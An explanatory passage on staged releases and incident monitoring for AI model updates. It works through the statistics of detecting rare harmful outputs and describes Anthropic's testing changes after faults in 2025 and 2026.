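A gradual release limits the harm from a bad update. If 1% of the example service's traffic goes to a new version, that version produces 100,000 outputs a day. An update that raises the rate to 50 in a million would cause about five incidents on the first day, with an over 99% chance of at least one. But if the rate is still one in a million, the new version has an incident only about once in ten days. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 30 days without an incident, even if all outputs were independent.

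After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. After the 2026 faults, it added broader tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, along with waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

Monitoring counts only the incidents that someone detects. If users report one harmful output in ten, a change in how often they report can look like a change in the rate of harmful outputs. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited its engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the 2025 faults. Monitoring also counts incidents only after they happen, so developers must rely mainly on safeguards and testing before release for harms where even one case would be a disaster.
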